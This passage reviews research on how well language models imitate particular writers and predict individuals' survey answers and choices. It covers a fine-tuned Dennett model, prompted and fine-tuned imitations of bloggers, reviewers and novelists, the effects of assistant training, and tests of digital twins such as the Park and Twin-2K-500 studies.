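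People mostly posted the samples they liked, so readers could not tell how often the models failed. If one output in ten is a good imitation, someone who generates ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one worth posting. Some projects also added prepared material. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) describe a virtual-reality Noam Chomsky that gave scripted replies to certain keywords. They wanted to measure how well a model could imitate a thinker when nobody picked its best answers.

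### The Dennett experiment

In March 2022, researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on the writing of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett gave them everything he had in digital form, and they turned 15 books and 269 articles into about three million tokens of training text. They trained the model on the full text four times.

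Dennett answered ten new questions, on subjects such as God, the self and whether animals can suffer, before the team collected any answers from the model. His answers ran from 40 to 122 words. The team then gave the model each question as part of an interview that ended with Dennett's name, and collected four continuations as answers. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have offended people, but they never selected for quality. They also cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform.

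The 425 participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick the real one. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Group | People | Questions each | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 5 | 24% |

The team had predicted that the experts would score at least 80 percent. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize Dennett's answer, their score of 51 percent means they recognized it about 39 percent of the time. They had extra help on two questions, where Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model did not. The experts scored 80 and 76 percent on those questions and averaged 44 percent on the other eight.

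The design also helped the model by giving it four chances per question to produce a convincing answer. Experts chose the average machine answer only about 12 percent of the time, a quarter as often as they chose Dennett's. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much an answer sounded like Dennett, the experts gave his own answers 3.7 and the machine's 2.3. Ordinary participants, who rated how much the answers sounded like a real philosopher, gave both about 3.1.

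The model did not simply copy its training text. The team searched that text for any run of six or more words that also appeared in the model's answers and found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of".

### Passing for Dennett and agreeing with him

One question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only 5 of the 25 experts identified this answer as Dennett's. Eleven picked a machine answer with the opposite view, that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires.

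The experts had a good reason for their choice, because the machine's answer fitted part of Dennett's record better than his own answer did. His early work suggests a generous attitude to machine beliefs, and he later told the team he wished he had added a sentence. He still held that a chess computer is a very limited agent, with beliefs about where the pieces are. A model trained on a person's record will tend to make this kind of error whenever the person says something the record does not suggest.

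Experts can also mistake a vague answer for Dennett's. The model's answer to whether people have free will described the question as complex and distinguished kinds of freedom, but the team's length limit cut it off, and it never stated whether people have free will. Even so, 11 experts took it for Dennett's answer, and only 8 chose the real one. Experts can recognize an imitation by spotting something Dennett would not say, which is hard when an answer makes so few claims.

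Other answers failed badly. In one, the model wrote that nobody can treat a dog badly, then wrote in the next sentence that a person can. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that the model did not reliably give Dennett's views, and that students might be tempted to consult it instead of reading him.

To test whether a model gives Dennett's answers, researchers would have to remove style from the comparison. Someone could rewrite his answer and the model's in the same neutral prose, and judges could then decide, without knowing which was which, whether the two agreed on each part of the question. The model would answer each question only once. Researchers would also need to compare it with a second model given only Dennett's general outlook, because many philosophers share that outlook. They would have to ask Dennett the same questions again some weeks later, because his own answers would not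 always match.

Suppose Dennett repeated his earlier answers to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a rival model matched him on 75. A model trained on his books that matched him on 76 would have learned almost nothing about him in particular, however well it wrote. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can run this test with him, but researchers have since run similar tests that compare models' answers with living people's survey answers.

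### Everyday writers

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models imitate 400 less prominent writers: 150 senders of emails at the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. One model summarized each held-out text. Another model received the summary and five other samples of the person's writing, and was asked to write the text in that person's style. Software trained on human writing then classified the result and the original as having the same author or different authors. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's texts classified as having the same author as the original, with and without the five samples.

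| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the model got 93 percent even without samples of the journalist's writing. The software was presumably responding to the subject and to the conventions of news writing. A fairer measure of imitation is how much the samples raised the scores, which was between 2 and 11 percentage points. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. A commercial detector of AI writing identified nearly all of GPT-4o's news articles, Reddit posts and blog posts as machine-made.

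*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, August 2026) concentrated on blogs, the hardest genre. It used 50 bloggers and a program called LUAR, trained on millions of Reddit posts to score how likely two sets of texts are to share an author. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. Posts by a language model given no information about the target blogger scored 0.484 against the target's own. Giving the model five samples of the target's writing raised the score to 0.508, about 9 percent of the way to 0.756. Written style profiles and lists of the blogger's favorite small words did no better.

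By this measure, the imitations were less like their targets than two unrelated bloggers are like each other. They still varied by target. Given one pair of machine texts aimed at the same blogger and one pair aimed at different bloggers, LUAR would rank the first pair as more alike about 92 percent of the time. The model gave each blogger a distinct style, but all its imitations also shared strong traits that set them apart from the bloggers' own writing. LUAR was trained on human writing, so its scores may exaggerate how odd those traits would seem to a human reader.

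Sawant also used a language model as a judge, but its scores were misleading. The judge listed five traits of a blogger's style from some of their posts, then checked new texts for those traits. Imitations that worked from a written profile showed 54 percent of the traits, while the blogger's own new posts showed 43 percent. The model that wrote the profile and the judge had both picked out the blogger's most obvious habits, which the imitations used more often than the blogger did.

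Newer models have not done much better from prompts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 with the most consistent styles, who should be the easiest to imitate. Each model read three reviews by one person, then imitated that person in a review of a different kind of product. Using LUAR again, they counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the person's real reviews as texts by one author usually are to each other. Five models succeeded between 0 and 2.5 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time.

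Gemini imitated the reviewers largely by copying them. Even when the prompt strongly warned against copying, its reviews contained 690 exact matches with sentences in the reviews it had read. The researchers found 58 matches when they compared one half of the real reviews with the other half. Gemini also reused a reviewer's complaint about buying "the Proctor-Silex", replacing the product name with "the off-brand torture device". A model that reuses old sentences has not learned how the reviewer would write a new one.

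### Thirty living authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how well language models and 28 human writers, nearly all from graduate programs in creative writing, could imitate 50 acclaimed authors. For each author, the models and writers received twenty excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in one passage from a book. They then wrote that passage in 200 to 450 words. The same 28 writers judged the results without knowing which were machine-made, and never judged their own work.

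At first the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked only from the prompt. The expert judges preferred the human version for quality in 83 percent of pairs and thought it closer to the author's style in 72 percent.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. They divided the books into excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn those descriptions back into the author's words. They left the test passage out of the training data. The experts now preferred the machine's version for quality in 62 percent of pairs and thought it closer to the author's style in 81 percent.

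A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), reports that the fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. A leading AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted texts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost $81 for the median author.

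However, imitators wrote the human versions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the authors' original passages because judges might have recognized them or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Atwood better than a talented young writer can, but not that it can pass for Atwood.

The models also did not have to come up with their own content. One expert praised a line in the imitation of Marilynne Robinson in which a woman's absence "became a presence of its own". The phrasing was new, but the missing woman and the narrator's longing for her came from Robinson's novel, by way of the description. This skill belongs to the first grade of reproduction, and a model could have it without being able to predict what Robinson would choose to write about next.

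### Why the results differ

| Study | People imitated | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | Dennett | Fine-tuning | Experts missed the real answer 49% of the time |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | 50 acclaimed authors | Prompting | Experts thought human imitators closer in style in 72% of pairs |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | 30 of those authors | Fine-tuning | Experts thought the model closer in style in 81% of pairs |
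| Wang and colleagues | 100 bloggers | Prompting | Software accepted 17 to 21% of the texts |
| Sawant | 50 bloggers | Prompting | Less similar than two unrelated bloggers |
| Gupta and Ishihara | 100 Amazon reviewers | Prompting | 0 to 2.5% success, apart from one model that copied |

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference in method. Prompting did poorly with both famous and ordinary authors, so fame alone does not make someone easy to imitate from a prompt. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon switched from prompting to fine-tuning, the experts' verdict reversed, even though the 30 authors used for fine-tuning were among the original 50. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much of each author's text as prompting did, and it changed the model's weights.

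A writer's fame may still matter once fine-tuning begins. GPT-4o's original training probably included Atwood's novels and a great deal about them, so fine-tuning may have strengthened what the model had already learned. That would help explain why authors with more text for fine-tuning did not get better imitations. It is also possible that even the smallest collection was large enough. The prices that Chakrabarty and colleagues give imply that the cheapest author's model used roughly 900,000 training tokens. By comparison, a blogger could qualify for Sawant's study with 200 training posts, or about 55,000 tokens at the average post length.

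The measures also differ, since human readers judged the fine-tuned models and software judged the imitations of ordinary writers, and the two may detect different things. But after fine-tuning, the AI detector stopped identifying the imitations of novelists as AI-written, so the improvement also showed up in a software test.

### What assistant training does to a model's range

A base model has only been through pretraining. Companies turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of helpful answers. In preference training, people or other models then compare pairs of outputs, and companies train the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

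Preference training can nearly eliminate a minority taste. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a letter that ends with a friendly summary, and 40 percent prefer one that ends without it. A model rewarded for satisfying the typical rater will learn to add the summary nearly every time. Thousands of comparisons reinforce this tendency, which makes it harder for the model to later imitate a woman whose letters have no summary.

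Gwern blames this process for a decline in imitation. Gwern's impression, which was not tested by experiment, is that GPT-3 understood "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is about a hundred times larger and had access to millions more tokens of Gwern's writing. Another possible cause Gwern mentions is that OpenAI deliberately blocks requests to write in a particular author's style, apparently for fear of copyright claims, though a model that refuses such a request may still be able to imitate the author.

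Controlled comparisons mostly suggest that assistant training makes models worse at predicting what people write. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their assistant versions on how well they predicted what a real person said next in a conversation. The base models gave human replies about as much probability as their own, while the assistants gave human replies a much lower probability than their own, which they rated very high. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that assistant training typically makes a model worse at predicting human Reddit posts, raising its perplexity by 50 to 100 percent.

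Assistants' higher perplexity might only mean that they are overconfident, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one word is penalized heavily when a person uses another. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using the choices of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. If overconfidence were the whole problem, an assistant's single best guess should be right as often as the base model's, but it was not. The base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but in the Qwen family of models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over several generations. The experiments tested choices such as whether a string of letters is an English word, so the results are only weak evidence about prose.

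Assistants also write with less variety than base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) had models write several stories from the same prompt. A base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and its assistant versions about 2.6. The assistants' stories won more than 97 percent of direct comparisons with the base model's, which helps explain why companies accept the loss of variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) traced the decline through each stage of training and found the sharpest drop at preference training. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model came closest to the range of human styles, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did very well.

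*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) concludes that assistant training does not make style less human, having found no statistically significant change across four pairs of models. But three of the four assistants moved further from human style, one by nearly 1,200 percent, and the fourth moved slightly closer. With so few pairs and such varied results, the study cannot rule out a large effect.

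There is better evidence that the damage is reversible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that further fine-tuning can bring a model's variety back toward that of the text it should match, and that some models start out too varied rather than too uniform. Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o when it was already an assistant, and it then beat the human imitators. It may still be easier to start from a base model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write like the human in a conversation with a chatbot, and those that began as base models came closer to real people's style.

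Assistant training therefore probably makes models worse at imitating a writer from a prompt, as Gwern suspects, but enough fine-tuning on one writer can undo much of the harm. These comparisons measure people in general, so they don't show how large the effect is for a single writer. A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model and its assistant version on one writer's work, then compare their perplexity on the writer's held-out text.

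Kang and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of model. A base model drafts several replies, and an assistant model picks the one that best fits the conversation, without editing it. This arrangement had the best overall accuracy and variety in their experiments. People did something similar in 2020 when they posted only GPT-3's best samples, but they chose the samples themselves.

### Training on an ordinary person's writing

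For ordinary people, fine-tuning would have to work with much less writing than a novelist produces. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, October 2026) describes a method between prompting and fine-tuning. Cho and Cheong left the language model's weights unchanged and represented each person by 128 numbers. Software adjusted these numbers until the model gave as much probability as possible to the person's own posts, and a small added network fed them to the model before each question. The adjustment took about 30 seconds for a new person.

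The test covered 360 people whose writing was not used in the main training. The model answered questions such as what the person does in the first ten minutes of a party where they know only one other guest. A separate program, trained on human posts, then estimated the person's personality from the answers.

The method scored 0.78 on Myers-Briggs types, which sort people along four either-or scales such as introvert or extravert. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Putting five of the person's posts in the prompt scored 0.66, and using another person's 128 numbers scored 0.47, so the person's own numbers contained some information about the individual. But forum users had chosen their own labels, and the program may have been reacting partly to favorite topics. Every method did poorly on the Big Five traits, which psychologists trust more, and on one set of people even the best method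 explained only about 4 percent of the variation. The four Myers-Briggs scales also allow only 16 types, each shared by millions of people, so a model could match a person's type without writing like that person.

Some bloggers have fine-tuned a model on their own posts. Before the Dennett experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel's team fine-tuned one on his blog of more than a million words, and it could sometimes sustain a philosophical argument for several hundred words. More recently, Lydia Nottingham fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, on her blog and named it LydClone. She liked the results and called them a "ghost, whisper, shadow of myself". She believed the model had learned the most from her posts about how she thinks. She planned to have it filter her reading and report on research papers each morning.

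Nottingham was the only judge of her model, and she has published samples but no scores. She thought it could give roughly her own thoughts on subjects she had not yet considered, which would be the fourth grade of reproduction and far more than any of the larger studies tested. She plans to check whether it can predict her opinions on things she has not encountered. For a fair test, she would have to write down each opinion before reading the model's version, because a plausible view in her own voice might persuade her that she had always held it.

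## Digital twins tested against people's own answers, 2024 to 2026

Multiple-choice questions avoid the main difficulty of the Dennett experiment, because a ticked box has no style to imitate, and they are easy to score. Researchers ask a person and that person's digital twin the same questions, then count how often the answers match. Several teams did this between 2024 and 2026, using records from about 3,000 Americans. One team reported that its twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. Another found only a weak correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. Both results can be right, because the teams asked different questions and measured success differently.

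### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* describes the best-known of these tests. Park, Zou and colleagues first published it in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it in late 2026, using a newer model. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked first about their life story, then about work, health, money, religion, politics and race. It followed a script that other researchers had written for an earlier project and added about 80 follow-up questions per person. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

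Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, and took a 44-item personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a twin, the team put a participant's transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. The model used in 2024, GPT-4o, picked the person's survey answer about 69 percent of the time. When the participants took the survey again, they matched their first answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the reported 85 percent.

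### What the 85 percent means

Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. A model should not be penalized for failing to predict day-to-day fluctuations, so researchers divide its accuracy by the test-retest agreement to get its normalized accuracy.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made the same calculation with data that anyone can download. In early 2025, a sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three rounds. Most of the questions covered personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The rest came from 16 experiments on common errors of judgment and a study of which products people would buy at which prices. Participants repeated the experiments and the pricing study in a fourth round, two weeks after the third began. GPT-4.1-mini used each person's other answers to predict their responses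 in both. Its accuracy was 71.72 percent, and participants' test-retest agreement was 81.72 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88 percent.

That sounds close to a perfect copy, but random guessing scored 59.17 percent, or 72 percent after normalizing. Guessing did so well because the scoring gave partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 scored 83 percent. A fairer measure is how far the twins got from random guessing toward the people's own consistency:

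(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

By that measure they got a little over halfway.

The same adjustment matters for the interview study. Park and colleagues gave no partial credit on the survey, but some answers are so common that a program could match 59.3 percent of people's responses by always choosing the most popular answer, without knowing anything about the individual. The table uses the revised paper's figures, which exclude 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

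| Source of the answers | Exact matches | Normalized accuracy | Progress from most popular answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer every time | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 77% | 6% |
| GPT-4o with the interview | 65.6% | 83% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
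| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 83 percent therefore represents less than a third of the available improvement. The newer model, given more information, achieved two-thirds of it, so it captured a substantial amount about individuals.

A twin's accuracy can also exceed a person's test-retest agreement. Suppose a man answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time, at random. His answers on two occasions will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says "yes" will match him 80 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 118 percent. So even a score of 100 percent would not prove that a twin had captured everything stable about a person.

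### What two hours of talk adds

Age, race, education, party and similar facts helped the twins very little on the survey. The interview raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by nine points over those facts alone. Some of that gain was simple retrieval. Park and colleagues estimate that, even after they removed the overlapping questions, the interview contains the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, an attentive human reader could also infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

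When the team deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The remaining fifth contained about 1,300 of the participant's words, or some 7,600 bits at one bit per character. That is close to the kilobyte in which Gwern thought many measurements of a person would fit, and it produced about three-quarters of the interview's benefit. Accuracy was still 68.7 percent when the team had a model reduce each transcript to bullet points, which removed most of the participant's way of speaking. These twins therefore relied almost entirely on the content of the interviews, whereas the imitations of novelists depended on style.

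The interview and survey data did not help the twins predict choices in the economic games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. The team converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28. Twins with only demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and twins with the interview and surveys had 0.29. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so a better prediction was possible. The twins chose whatever earned the most money more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

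Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterward. Academics can apply to see the survey answers and the twins' predictions, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the twins that used them.

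### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. Its 23 researchers, nearly all at Columbia University, included several who had created Twin-2K-500. Between April and June 2025, they invited that project's participants to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 accepted. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had it respond to the same studies in that person's place.

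The researchers compared these full twins with simpler versions. Accuracy here includes partial credit, as in Twin-2K-500. Correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
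| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The model with no personal information scored above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences.

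Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted the people they were supposed to copy:

1. Insufficient individuation: the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
2. Stereotyping: the full twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic facts than to those of the actual people.
3. Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
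4. Ideological bias: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were also more comfortable with technology, including hiring algorithms.
5. Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and made too few mistakes.

The earlier Twin-2K-500 data contain clear examples of the last two. About 45 percent of participants supported increased deportations, but 74 percent of the twins opposed them, although each twin's prompt included the person's party and political ideology. In another question, a flu kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. Asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins correctly answered 54. The human participants mostly guessed, and a high or low number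 in the question influenced their guesses.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because even a good twin might resemble another twin more than it resembles its subject. People's answers contain chance variation that no model could predict, while two versions of the same model share most of their tendencies. Even so, when Park and colleagues ran similar comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5, twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often (73 percent) than with a model given no information about the person (64 percent). They also showed almost no political lean. Across eight statistical measures of distortion, using interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts alone typically cut the error by about half, but it did not reduce hyper-rationality.

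So the distortions are not an unavoidable result of using a language model. The weak correlations in the 19 studies may be harder to fix, partly because the participants' records seem to contain too little relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained conventional statistical software separately on each outcome, using the full records and actual answers of up to 650 participants. The software's average correlation stayed below 0.29, even with training that the twins did not have. Answers about personality and money apparently reveal little about whether a person would share a particular news story. The twins still had an advantage, because the software needed about 180 people's answers to a new question to match their correlation.

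### Two kinds of correlation

Some studies report correlations above 0.8 between digital twins' answers and people's own, and others report 0.2, partly because researchers calculate the correlation in two ways. They can compare one person with their twin across many questions, to see whether both give high and low answers to the same questions. Or they can compare many people with their twins on one question, to see whether the people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

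In this invented example, three people rate four statements from 1 to 7, and the number in parentheses is the twin's answer.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cara | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My family comes first | 7 (6) | 6 (7) | 5 (6) | 0 |
| I enjoy my work | 4 (5) | 6 (5) | 5 (4) | 0 |
| Most strangers can be trusted | 3 (4) | 2 (3) | 4 (3) | 0 |
| My taxes are too low | 1 (2) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 0 |
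| Correlation across questions | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | |

Every twin is within one point of its person on every statement, which gives an accuracy of 83 percent with partial credit. The correlations across questions are also high. But the twins have learned only that most people care more about their families than about paying higher taxes. They don't show who agrees more than whom on any statement. Ana's twin is closer to Ben than Ben's own twin is, missing his answers by a total of three points instead of four.

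The personality test in the interview study is a real example of this. Twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 across each person's traits, but their typical error, 0.65 on a five-point scale, was the same as if the team had predicted the average score for everyone. That correlation came from patterns common to people in general. With the interview and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, so those twins did learn something about individuals.

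Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they ran the Twin-2K-500 tasks on newer models, including several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Correlations were medium to large across questions but mostly below 0.30 across people. On about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than chance.

The method of calculation does not explain the whole gap. Park and colleagues also estimated how well their best twins distinguished people on attitude questions with graded answers. The correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.76 when people retook the survey. Their method estimates the link between underlying views, which gives a somewhat higher figure than an ordinary correlation, but 0.64 is still far above 0.197. Those twins had read a long interview and the person's answers to other questions in the same survey, and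 people's views on related subjects tend to go together. Someone's views on abortion, religion and the courts reveal a lot about their view of premarital sex, but not much about which news stories they share.

### Right about the average, wrong about the individual

A twin can reproduce the result of a well-known experiment without containing any useful information about the person it models. Wang, Hunt and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), using 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In one, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with lives at stake. They prefer the gamble more strongly when the question describes the outcomes as deaths rather than as lives saved. The change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, a reasonable match.

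The researchers then tested whether the twins could predict which people leaned unusually far toward the gamble. They subtracted the average answer for each wording from everyone's answers, so that a twin's response to the wording itself would not count. The remaining correlation between people and their twins was 0.003, which means a person's own twin predicted their leaning essentially no better than a randomly chosen twin would have.

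The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Wang and colleagues calculated how far twins with these correlations could reduce the number of people a researcher needs to survey. With an unlimited supply of twins, the largest possible reduction in an estimate's variance is roughly the square of the correlation, which is 6.7 percent for 0.260 and less than a tenth of a percent for 0.028. In a study of 1,000 people, the smaller reduction is equivalent to adding about one participant.

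These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and many of the experiments had no obvious connection with anything in the person's record. The team therefore tried predicting how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate the other party's hostility toward them, a subject on which the record should help more. With six models, the average correlations ranged from 0.017 to 0.222. These results were better, but a longer description of the person did not reliably improve the estimates.

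Peng and colleagues suggest that current digital twins are better described as "comparative profiles". The term fits their own results, in which twins were modestly useful for ranking people, but it would overstate how well twins performed in most of these 12 experiments.

### Training on choices instead of prompting

All the twins so far were general models given information about a person in a prompt. In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model they had trained on human choices, in *Nature*. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Each training text described an experiment in words and listed one participant's choices in order. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training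 data better than psychologists' mathematical models did.

Centaur adapts to individuals in a limited way. Before it predicts someone's fiftieth choice in a gambling game, it reads the first 49, which may show that the player is cautious. But it carries nothing over from one experiment to another and has no information about the rest of the player's life. Its success shows that a model can learn how people in general behave in such tasks and adjust quickly to one person.

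Critics objected to the larger claim that Centaur captures human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and that it could give a reaction time of one millisecond. A model could fail in both ways and still predict gambling choices well. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University raised a more serious problem for predicting people in new situations. They removed the instructions from some experiments, or replaced them with a command to give a particular answer. In some tasks Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the standard psychological models did. It apparently relied on patterns in the sequence of choices and made little use of the question, an approach that would not help with a new question.

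When Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, the twins performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of the questions and the difference between the new studies and Centaur's training.

Fine-tuning on human answers worked better when the test used the same questions as the training. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on the interviews, surveys and answers of some participants, then tested it on others. The trained model matched 75.2 percent of their survey answers, up from 69.0 percent before training and more than Claude Opus 5.5 matched with a prompt. The method requires hundreds of other people to have already answered the question, so it can't predict a thought that only one person might have.

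### Whether newer models do better

The clearest comparisons give an older and a newer model the same task. In the table, higher is better except for the money games, where the figure is the typical error and lower is better.

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, from the interview | GPT-4o: 65.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 69.4% |
| Survey answers, from the interview and surveys | GPT-4o: 68.3% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.8% |
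| Choices in money games, from the interview | GPT-4o: 0.284 | Claude Opus 5.5: 0.285 |
| Views of the other party (correlation) | GPT-4.1-mini: 0.190 | GPT-5.4: 0.222 |
| Views of the other party (correlation) | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.017 | Llama 4 Scout: 0.111 |
| Views of the other party (correlation) | Qwen3.5-27B: 0.195 | Qwen3.8-27B: 0.187 |

Digital twins have improved by about four percentage points on stated attitudes but have not improved on the money games. Other comparisons are also mixed. Peng and colleagues repeated their studies with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found them no better overall than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's correlation rose to 0.232 when they turned off the random variation in its answers. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash was no more accurate than two older DeepSeek models, but it reproduced 11 of 16 known experimental effects, compared with 7 for each of the older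 models.

Letting a model think for longer did not help either. Park and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 at several levels of effort on 64 participants. At the highest level it wrote about 12 times as much as at medium effort, but its accuracy was 72.4 percent at both. Extra reasoning often helps a model solve a hard mathematics problem, but it cannot supply a fact about a person that the transcript leaves out, and the model presumably made the easy inferences at once.

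Better models could still improve these results greatly. A model with more knowledge of people could extract more from the same interview, as the gains from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 show. But where even software trained on hundreds of a person's real answers predicts poorly, a different kind of data about that person would probably help more than a better model. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing what people say about themselves with observed behavior, such as a log of their computer use.

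### Which grades of reproduction the tests reach

The survey questions test stated opinions, the second of the four grades. A twin given a long interview and answers to related questions can now predict many of those opinions. It distinguishes between individuals too well for general knowledge of Americans to explain its success. Nobody has shown this for a person who left only ordinary emails and letters. The interviewer asked directly about politics, religion and money, which many people never write about.

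Evidence for the third grade, choices in new situations, is much weaker. The money games and the 19 new studies come closest to testing it, and in both, a detailed record made the predictions little or no more accurate. Even these tests offered a short list of options, whereas in real life people often have to notice first that there is a decision to make.

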